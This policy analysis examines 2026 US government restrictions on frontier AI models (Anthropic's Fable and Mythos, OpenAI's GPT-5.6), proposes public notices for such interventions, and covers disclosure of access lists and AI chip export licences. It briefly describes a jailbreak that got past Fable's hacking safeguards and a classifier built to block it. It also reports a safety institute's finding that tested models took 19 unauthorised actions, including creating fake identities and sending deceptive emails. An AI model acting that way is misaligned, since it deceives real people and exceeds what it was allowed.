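He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June and announced this on X, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a letter seen by Reuters listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models,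 and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms remain undisclosed. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Anthropic gave a longer account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sent those to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so readers cannot tell which, if any, officials had demanded.

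According to the same post, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government acted as it did, or why CAISI rejected Anthropic's first fixes. CAISI may have meant something narrower, but the public has only Anthropic's summary.

Fable returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane says the episode lasted 18 days, Axios says 20, and others say 19. Government involvement may have continued after the legal controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials over wider access to Mythos, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations could use it.

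### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The OpenAI case left even less of an official record. On 24 June the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Information reported that he wrote in a memo the next day that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". A source told Axios that the request came from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its Office of the National Cyber Director, and that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

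OpenAI confirmed the request when it began the preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It did not name the offices or give their reasons. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said that it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback.

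On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a general release after more testing by CAISI. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about timing and scope rested entirely with the companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

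Both accounts could be accurate. Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing requirement, so OpenAI could probably have launched without breaking any law. The government may have offered "feedback" on each customer, which OpenAI treated as a decision. But other officials described the arrangement much as Altman did. On 13 June an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

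The White House would have helped OpenAI more by stating its position at the start. If officials had written "no legal authority claimed" in a notice of the request, OpenAI's customers could have asked why the company was waiting, and its lawyers could have planned accordingly. The White House did not say publicly that no permission was needed until 12 days after the request became public, when the restriction was about to end anyway.

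| Fact | When it happened | Who told the public | When the public learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable and Mythos | 12 June | Anthropic | Same day |
| Legal grounds for the order | 12 June | Reuters and Bloomberg, from copies of the letter | Within four days |
| Partial lifting for Mythos | 26 June | Semafor | Same day |
| Withdrawal of the order | 30 June | Lutnick, on X | Same day |
| Rejection of Anthropic's first fixes | Between 12 and 30 June | Axios, from an unnamed official | 3 July |
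| Lack of interagency review | 12 June | Kessler, answering questions in Congress | About five weeks later |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Unknown, but by 24 June | The Information | 25 June |
| Offices that made the request | Unknown, but by 24 June | Axios, from an unnamed source | 25 June |
| CAISI's further testing of GPT-5.6 | Before 7 July | Axios, from an unnamed source | 7 July |
| OpenAI's "many changes" | Before 9 July | Altman, without details | 9 July |

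The public heard about most of the restrictions quickly, because companies announced them or someone leaked them, but it learned much less about how officials made their decisions. The Commerce Department volunteered only one fact in the table, that its own order had ended.

### The contents of an intervention notice

On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that could almost serve as a template for a notice. They asked for every legal authority he relied on and the factual basis for the military intelligence finding. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised concerns with the developer, what would persuade officials to restore access, and who would decide.

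Every notice should name the model and the office that acted, and describe the action separately from its practical effect. The effect matters to customers as much as to the developer. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before Anthropic switched it off, and that nobody in Washington had told them anything.

The start date should be the date of the first demand, even if an official made it by telephone. More than four hours before the letter arrived, the government told Anthropic to take its models down, according to the company's source. Officials should update the notice when they ease a restriction, but enter an end date only when all conditions have ended, because a developer that must keep a promise to avoid a new order is still under government influence.

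Under "legal authority", officials should cite a specific provision or write "none claimed". They should also describe the category of risk in plain language. The phrase "diversion to military intelligence" repeats a regulation's wording and could describe a model that spies had already used or one that they might want someday. It would be more useful for officials to report that a tester had bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking requests, and to state whether the government had confirmed this itself.

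The conditions listed in the notice should include any product changes that officials requested. Fable's users could at least read about the new classifier and its false alarms, but users of GPT-5.6 don't know which of its refusals, if any, result from a government request. The notice should also cover what the developer must do to have the restriction lifted, who decides whether it has done enough, and where it can appeal.

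| Field | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Office that acted | Commerce Department, reportedly at President Trump's direction | Two White House offices, according to an unnamed source |
| Action | Licence required for access by any foreign national | Request to limit the launch to partners the government had approved |
| Practical effect | Anthropic disabled both models for all users | About 20 partners had access at first |
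| Start | 12 June | Preview began 26 June. *Unknown:* date of the request |
| End | Eased for Mythos 26 June; withdrawn 30 June, with a right to reimpose | General release 9 July. *Unknown:* whether any conditions continue |
| Legal authority | Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1); export regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) | None claimed |
| Category of risk | Diversion to foreign military intelligence. *Unknown:* the evidence | Hacking ability similar to Mythos, according to an unnamed source. *Unknown:* the test results |
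| Conditions | Three commitments. *Unknown:* their exact terms, and whether officials required the new classifier | "Many changes". *Unknown:* what they were and who asked for them |
| Route to lifting | Apply for a licence or satisfy officials' concerns. *Unknown:* the standard | More testing by CAISI. *Unknown:* the standard and any deadline |
| Appeal | None in the 30 June letter. *Unknown:* whether officials offered one earlier | *Unknown* |

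Officials could have filled in most of the unknown entries in a few words, because they must have known what they requested and when. The evidence and test results are harder to publish, but a notice can record that they exist and who produced them.

A notice about a restriction on an unreleased model could reveal a product that the developer has not announced, or affect investors' view of the company. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before the June order. Officials could file the notice on time but withhold the model's name until the developer announces it or a fixed period ends. This reason for withholding the name did not apply to Fable, because its users could see that it had disappeared.

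### De Mooy's five questions

A notice tells people what officials did, but it doesn't help a developer predict what they will do next. In De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026), AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy turns to the review process itself. She accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. But a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the process:

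1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public be told, and when?

The June cases do badly on all five. De Mooy's question about access concerns the choice of trusted partners, which raises separate problems. Her answers to the other questions amount to published thresholds, a fixed review period that ends in release, written reasons, a right of appeal, and regular public reporting.

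### Published thresholds

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. She points out that export rules have long included public limits, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. BIS could do something similar for AI. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could publish a control in an existing temporary category of the export list, so every developer would see the same rule.

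The easiest number to publish is the amount of computation used to train a model. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, but they can also deliberately stay below the threshold. For example, if a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a method that is twice as efficient would produce an equally capable model with 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the US threshold would no longer apply. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous abilities with little extra computation.

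A threshold based on hacking tests would measure the danger more directly, but officials would have to keep the tests secret. Tests also miss some risks. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy because, although it found bugs in two web browsers, it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But the company warned that no benchmark could capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

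In the Anthropic case, Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a threshold based on raw capability would apply equally to both, even though Fable has much stronger safeguards. A threshold based on the finished product would distinguish between them but might not account for what happens if the safeguards fail.

De Mooy proposes using the threshold as a screen for which models get a closer look, alongside capability tests and checks on later changes to the model. This is sensible and reduces the reward for gaming the threshold, provided officials can still review models below it. That discretion would make reviews somewhat less predictable for developers, so officials should publish the types of capability that trigger a review and a rough level for each, keep the test questions secret, and file a notice whenever they ask to review a model below the threshold.

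### A fixed clock

Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of government access, but De Mooy argues that the GPT-5.6 case showed how much this limit leaves unclear. Nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June, according to Axios' source, so the public cannot tell whether the government's involvement lasted more than 30 days.

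When the period ends is just as important. The order's 30 days run only until the release to trusted partners, so the period would have ended on 26 June, and the 13 days when only selected partners could use GPT-5.6 would not have counted. A limit on how long the public waits would have to run until general release or set a separate maximum for the partner stage.

A fixed review period can cause problems. CAISI is small, and several developers could submit models in the same month, so reviewers might rush. They might also stretch an easy review to fill the time. A developer could use up the period by answering questions slowly. To address these problems, the rules should pause the period while the government waits for something it has requested, and the notice should record each pause. The period should still have a limit, because a developer planning a launch needs to know the latest date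 it will get an answer.

A longer review might not have prevented the Fable dispute. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers found their technique within days of release.

### Release by default

Under De Mooy's proposal, the developer could release its model when the review period ended unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Without that default, officials can delay a model indefinitely by never finishing the review.

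The obvious danger of an automatic deadline is that reviewers run out of time on a model that is unsafe. At some point in June, CAISI and the NSA thought Anthropic's fixes were not good enough. If a deadline had fallen then, Fable would have returned with safeguards that the government's own testers had rejected. Anthropic's evidence suggests the immediate harm might have been small, but nobody could count on that with every model.

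How serious this danger is depends mostly on whether officials can still stop a release after the deadline. They moved quickly against Fable, sending their letter the day after Jassy's call. If that power is lawful, release by default is fairly safe for a model that runs on the company's servers, because the company can switch it off. If the courts decide that using a model remotely is not an export, officials would have no obvious way to act in time, and Congress would need to give them an emergency power before adopting De Mooy's rule. Nobody can recall copies of a model with downloadable weights, so a deadline alone should not settle its release, although the leaked framework reportedly leaves such models out.

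Officials facing a deadline might issue a hasty restriction to avoid blame for a disaster. That would still be better than an unexplained delay, because they would have to sign the restriction and give a reason. An emergency order should lapse after a short period unless officials renew it in writing, whereas Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice".

Release by default would change little if a developer were afraid to use it. No law clearly prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and the White House later said the choice was entirely the company's. OpenAI waited because it thought cooperation was the best path to a broad release. A public clock would at least show that the review period had ended and the developer was still withholding the model.

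### Written reasons and appeals

De Mooy would require every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each outcome would need a written explanation based on published standards. Using the same list for every review would make cases easier to compare. GPT-5.6, for example, would count as a limited deployment followed by a release, probably with conditions. But the White House's public statement makes it sound as though OpenAI chose its own launch date.

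Publishing written reasons is hardest to justify when the reason is a flaw that attackers could use. A detailed explanation of the Fable jailbreak might have helped people repeat it before Anthropic fixed it. But Anthropic published a general description on the day of the order, saying the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Sacks discussed the jailbreak publicly that weekend. Officials could have confirmed the general description without adding to the danger, and given Anthropic the full evidence privately.

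Written reasons might also discourage warnings. A spokesperson for Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and its supplier, said that the company does not share the details of its security discussions with governments. The notice can leave out the source and still include whether the government tested the claim. But reviewers need to know the source's identity, because a warning could come from a competitor.

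Officials could also comply by giving a vague reason. Lutnick's written reason, a reference to military intelligence, explained very little. De Mooy's requirement to set out the evidence and the standard would make vagueness harder, but someone outside the department would still need to read the explanation and have the power to reject it.

For routine reporting, she proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These figures would include reviews that end without a restriction, which may never produce a notice. Readers could then distinguish a year in which officials restricted two of the three models they reviewed from one in which they restricted two of forty. Each restriction would still need a prompt notice, especially since CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

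De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority. Anthropic got Fable back in under three weeks by sending engineers to Washington and negotiating almost daily. A formal appeal might well have taken longer, and it could have harmed the negotiations. An appeal would be more useful to a developer with less access to cabinet members, or against conditions that continue after a model returns. According to Axios, Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June at the president's direction, so even an appeal to another department would have gone to officials who answer to the president.

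## What to publish about who gets early or restricted access

When officials allow a model to be released to some organisations but not others, a notice that describes only the model doesn't identify who received it. In 2026 the US government helped to shape several lists of organisations with access, but it didn't publish the names or explain how it chose them.

### How a company and a government build a list

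A developer setting up a restricted access tier first decides what to offer, such as a model with fewer safeguards against hacking requests, and what kind of organisation should have it. It then invites applicants, checks who they are and how well they protect their own systems, and gives accounts to those that pass. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for its Mythos models, and OpenAI's Daybreak are tiers for cyber defence. Until the summer, each company chose the members of its own programme.

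A government can influence who gets access by proposing names, as Executive Order 14409 allows for trusted partners. Section 2(c)(iii) of the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order doesn't define the "other trusted partners" who receive a model after the government's review.

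Officials can also vet the developer's list and may strike names from it. Tokenfeed, a small AI news site, reported that the White House had refused Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations then using Mythos, partly because it feared the government itself would get less use of the model. That report needs better confirmation. If it is right, the refusal was either temporary or not binding, because Anthropic added 150 organisations on 2 June.

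Finally, officials can exclude a whole class of users, as the June export controls did with foreign nationals.

Applicants can't tell whether an official or the developer rejected them. A water company that an official has struck off the list may think that Anthropic turned it down. The record therefore needs to attribute decisions by stating how many names officials proposed, how many they objected to, and what the developer did about each objection.

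### Annex A and the GPT-5.6 preview

Under Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which brought Mythos 5 back into limited use, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in Annex A or to their foreign employees. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos at an American company on the list but not at a French bank. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was still unclear the day after the letter which companies were on the list.

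Anthropic's own list had been longer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. The 150 newest members came from 15 countries, so Annex A left Glasswing's foreign members without the new model. Semafor had reported that US officials were worried about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That concern might justify removing one company, but not, by itself, leaving out every organisation in every allied country.

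Annex A lost its legal force on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, but Anthropic kept limiting access by country. In September it offered the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. Outsiders cannot tell how much that set overlaps with Annex A.

OpenAI's list for the GPT-5.6 preview was much smaller, with about 20 partners. Quartz reports that Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way to access the model. It is still unclear whether officials approved these partners or only commented on them.

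Knowing how many of OpenAI's proposed customers officials objected to would largely settle this. If they objected to none, they may have done little more than read the list. If they objected to five and OpenAI dropped all five, they had a veto in practice, whatever the White House called it.

The 13-day preview gave the partners a head start over customers who would otherwise have had the model on the same day. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" until the government made its request.

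### Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle

In mid-July the government's role appeared to grow from single models to the companies' standing programmes. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter for its main claim, that officials were now dictating who could use the latest models. Only one person said that future rollouts under programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of the partners. The White House again denied that it approves releases. Constantin describes government approval of the two partner lists as already in force, but relies on CNBC, so this isn't a second confirmation.

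The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July, according to *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026). Section 2(d) of the executive order requires the Treasury and the security agencies to form a body that coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms them and decides which patches come first. The section does not mention choosing who may use a model, but a person familiar with the matter also told CNBC that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access.

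One reason to combine the two jobs is that the clearinghouse should learn which industries have the worst unpatched flaws, and defenders in those industries may need the strongest models. But officials could also use early access to reward companies that share information about their weaknesses, which might make it hard for a company that joined Gold Eagle voluntarily to leave.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and the private participants were unnamed. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts still thought the government had oversold the programme, though it could help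 organisations decide what to patch first. The claim that Gold Eagle has power over access still rests on an unnamed source.

Companies wanted trusted-partner status all the same. On 9 September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders did not understand the programme.

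### The request about British testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading developers' models before release by voluntary agreement. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico broke the news of the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

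A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, nobody had published the policy. Anthropic has said that the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the June launch, so either the policy is newer than the official suggested or it allowed British testing once the Americans had done theirs.

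The order of testing matters because a second team can find things the first one missed. In July the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safeguards turned off. Nolan reported that it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. However, every extra copy or account before launch is another way for a model to leak, and a government may reasonably want to patch its own networks first.

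Publishing a notice of this request would have sacrificed very little secrecy. The notice could have named the office, the two developers, the stated reason and the event that would end the restriction, which was the completion of the US review. The British institute would also have needed a date, because if the US review takes the full 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, British testers get the model at the same time as everyone else.

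Other allied governments know less about their position. In August Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution thinks the June restrictions harmed the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad, because they gave other countries another reason to build their own. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) calls for a more coherent policy that increases transparency. Allies would still dislike a rule that excludes them, but they could plan around it if it were published.

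### Four levels of disclosure

Officials could publish only the rules for getting access, add counts of those who got it, add their names after a delay, or publish the names immediately. Each level in the table includes the information in the rows above it.

| Level | Risk that listed organisations become targets | Commercial confidentiality | Advantage to those chosen | Smaller firms, researchers and allied governments |
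|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria only | None | No customers revealed | Nobody outside can check whether officials follow the criteria | Can decide whether to apply, but not whether applying is worthwhile |
| Counts by sector and country | Low, except where a group has very few members | Low, with the same exception | Visible for an industry or country, not for a company | Can see whether organisations like them get in |
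| Names after a delay | Moderate, and lower once defenders have patched | Moderate, since an old customer list is worth less | Rivals learn who had a head start after it is over | Can challenge a pattern, but too late for that model |
| Names at once | Highest, especially for small operators | Highest | Rivals can object in time, but a listing may also serve as an official endorsement | Can object in time, but attackers can see who lacks the model |

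The case for publishing criteria is strong in every programme. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing that a partner must operate critical infrastructure and pass a security audit helps applicants a lot and tells attackers almost nothing useful. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) cites people in the industry who say that companies that weren't briefed on the framework may stay out because they don't know enough about it.

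The criteria should cover whether independent researchers and foreign organisations can apply, and who goes first when there are too few places. They should also bar officials from rejecting applicants over unrelated disputes with the government. Londoño of the Cato Institute told PBS in June that vague selection rules could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Three months later, in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick explained why the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He was talking about a developer, not an applicant for early access, but if officials judge applicants the same way, a bank with excellent security could lose its place over an unrelated dispute.

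Publishing counts adds a check on whether officials follow the criteria, and there is a precedent. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it gave the number of new members and countries and some of the industries, such as power and healthcare, but declined to name the members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Later that month, officials published less than this about Annex A.

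An entry reading "South Korea, telecoms: 1" would nearly identify the company, because the country has only a few large operators. Officials could merge any group with fewer than five members into a broader one, such as "Asia, communications". They should still publish the exact total, because otherwise nobody can tell when they have added or removed members.

The case for publishing names immediately is weakest for small operators. An attacker who wants to use Mythos might find it easier to steal a login from a rural hospital than from Microsoft. The list would also expose organisations missing from it. If it named 12 of a country's 15 largest banks, attackers would know which three to try first. These dangers are much smaller for a company like Apple or Cisco, whose membership is already public, so any partner should be free to name itself.

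Confidentiality is a weaker reason to hide names for long. A rival AI company could use a new customer list to poach buyers, but the list becomes less useful once the model is on general sale. However, Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that organisations seeking trusted-partner status may have to give the government sensitive information. Those details in application files should stay out of the public record at every level. The names of refused applicants should also stay out unless they agree to be named, because customers might read a refusal as a finding of poor security.

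The best default is to publish the criteria before applications open, the number of organisations with access every month while the tier exists, and their names when the model goes on general release or after six months, whichever comes first. Under this rule, the names of the 20 GPT-5.6 partners would have been published on 9 July. The names of Glasswing's first members, who joined in April, would have been published in October, even though Mythos had not gone on general release. An organisation that can show a specific danger from being named should be able to stay anonymous for longer, but the published total should still include it.

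Publishing the list of who has access after six months does little to help a security firm that loses contracts to a listed competitor in the first six weeks. Earlier publication wouldn't give the firm the model either. The firm needs a quick decision on its own application and a limit on how long the restricted stage can last.

### Looking for favouritism in the numbers

Aggregate figures can reveal unfair treatment without identifying anyone, if they cover refusals and waiting times as well as approvals. Suppose 100 organisations seek early access to a model. Officials propose 40 of them to the developer, and the other 60 apply on their own.

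| | Proposed by an official | Applied by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40 | 60 |
| Met the published criteria | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, approved | 27 | 15 |
| Of these, refused | 2 | 5 |
| Of these, undecided after 60 days | 1 | 10 |
| Approved without meeting the criteria | 4 | 0 |
| Median wait for a decision | 9 days | 41 days |

Overall, 31 of the 40 organisations that officials proposed got access (78%), against 15 of the other 60 (25%). That gap alone is weak evidence that the proposals affected who got access. Three-quarters of the proposed organisations met the criteria, compared with only half of the others, so officials may have proposed stronger candidates.

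It is fairer to compare only the applicants that met the criteria. Among these, 90% of the proposed organisations got access, compared with 50% of the others. If the 30 unproposed organisations had also got access at the 90% rate, 27 of them would have had the model instead of 15. If a proposal made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance fewer than two times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test).

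Publishing only refusal rates would hide most of the problem. Officials refused 7% of the qualified organisations they had proposed and 17% of those that applied by themselves, a difference that might not attract much attention. The larger difference is in the undecided cases, where a third of the qualified organisations that applied by themselves were still waiting after 60 days. An official can keep a company out without refusing it if the model will be on general sale before the decision is due. The four approvals outside the criteria also need an explanation, since none of the 30 unqualified organisations that applied by themselves was approved.

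The difference in waiting times could have an innocent explanation. Officials may have proposed and prioritised hospitals and power companies because an attack there would do the most harm. If so, the published criteria should include that priority, and readers could check the explanation by comparing organisations within one sector. If power companies that officials proposed also wait 9 days while other qualified power companies wait 41, sector priority does not explain the difference.

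The method works less well for short lists. With only 10 qualified applicants in each group, the same approval rates would mean 9 approvals in one group and 5 in the other, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. A preview with 20 partners, like the one for GPT-5.6, might therefore be inconclusive by itself, so officials should publish running totals across models.

Officials could also manipulate the figures by deciding that applicants they disfavour had failed the criteria. It would be safer if that judgement were first made by someone who does not know which organisations officials proposed. The figures leave out organisations that never applied because nobody told them about the programme, so the record should include how many invitations went out and to what kinds of organisation.

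Counts can show favouritism only between the groups they are broken down by. The invented table would not show whether approved companies had given more money to the president's party, and officials are unlikely to publish that breakdown. Journalists with the companies' names could check them against public donation records, so officials should eventually release the names even when the monthly figures look fair.

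## What to publish about chips, data centres and cloud hosting

Access lists determine who can use a finished model, but officials can influence AI much earlier, through the chips and data centres that developers need. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to the public takes more. A developer that can't buy enough of them has to build a smaller model, wait, or rent capacity from another company. A government can also inspect, tax or shut down a data centre on its own territory.

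Government decisions about chips, data centres and cloud hosting produce more paperwork than a phone call about a model's launch date, because exporters need licences and data centres need land, electricity and finance. US law makes some of this paperwork public but keeps much of it confidential, often for reasons that have little to do with security.

### Chip licences

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and its rival AMD need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS refused these licences by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing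 Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

The Commerce Department publishes the rule but not the licences. An older export law, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), required the department to withhold licence information unless the secretary found that releasing it was in the national interest. Congress kept that arrangement in section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick could publish a licence if he made that finding, but nobody outside Congress can make him.

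Members of Congress have better access. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand licence files from the department, as Congressman Gregory Meeks's office explained when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power over planned chip sales to China. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 law.

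Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, out of the 3,444,160 that companies had requested, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In one application, Nvidia sought 445,000 H200s for the Chinese internet company Tencent, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia got permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

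AMD got permission to sell another 75,000 chips to a ByteDance subsidiary and another 75,000 to Oriental Power Holdings, a Tencent subsidiary. Each group could therefore buy 150,000 chips in total, but someone reading one licence at a time would see only half of that and might not recognise the subsidiary's name. A public record needs to name each buyer's ultimate parent and add up the chips licensed to each parent's subsidiaries.

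It also needs to distinguish approvals from deliveries. BIS had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia's August accounts put its H200 sales to China at less than 1% of quarterly data centre revenue, and the company later said it had stopped shipping them. This was partly because Beijing had first blocked the imports and then let in small amounts. The figure of 879,868 therefore greatly overstates China's new computing power.

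Before the release, journalists had to estimate each company's allowance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put it at up to 100,000 chips, a third more than the 75,000 in most of the reported Nvidia approvals. However, BIS had dated its tables 11 May and may have changed the allowances afterwards.

Dates also help readers judge officials fairly. Mast stressed that Alibaba and Tencent were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If the record had included each buyer's status on the day of approval, readers could have seen which companies were already listed when officials approved the sales.

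The files were six months old when Mast released them, and he chose what to release. A future chairman from the president's party might release nothing. Dated entries for every application would also help test claims about how officials reached their decisions. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*The Information's U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Submission and decision dates would show whether the H200 applications moved faster than others, though they wouldn't prove that Kessler had pressed staff.

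### The 2025 reporting law

Congress passed a law on licence reporting shortly before the H200 policy changed. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce secretary to report annually to one House committee and one Senate committee, starting by August 2026, if funds are available. For each licence application, the report must include the applicant, item, end user and its location, estimated value, decision and submission date. It must also include the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which officials verify that a buyer is using the goods as promised.

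Only the aggregate statistics escape the confidentiality rule. The public can learn how many applications BIS approved, but not who made them.

The law's narrow scope is a bigger problem for AI chips. It covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Commerce Department's Entity List or Military End-User List. The January rule bars companies on the Entity List and military end users from case-by-case review. If BIS follows its own rule, the annual report to Congress will include almost none of the H200 sales BIS approves, and will mostly cover applications it was likely to refuse. Alibaba and Tencent are on a separate Pentagon list, which does not trigger the reporting requirement.

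Even for the buyers it covers, the law does not require disclosure of the number of chips, the licence conditions or any payment to the government. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would fill part of this gap by requiring that Congress be notified of chip sales to adversaries before they happen, as it already is for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026), despite opposition from the White House. Lawmakers could then object in time, but the public would still need a published version of the notice.

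### Payments and equity stakes

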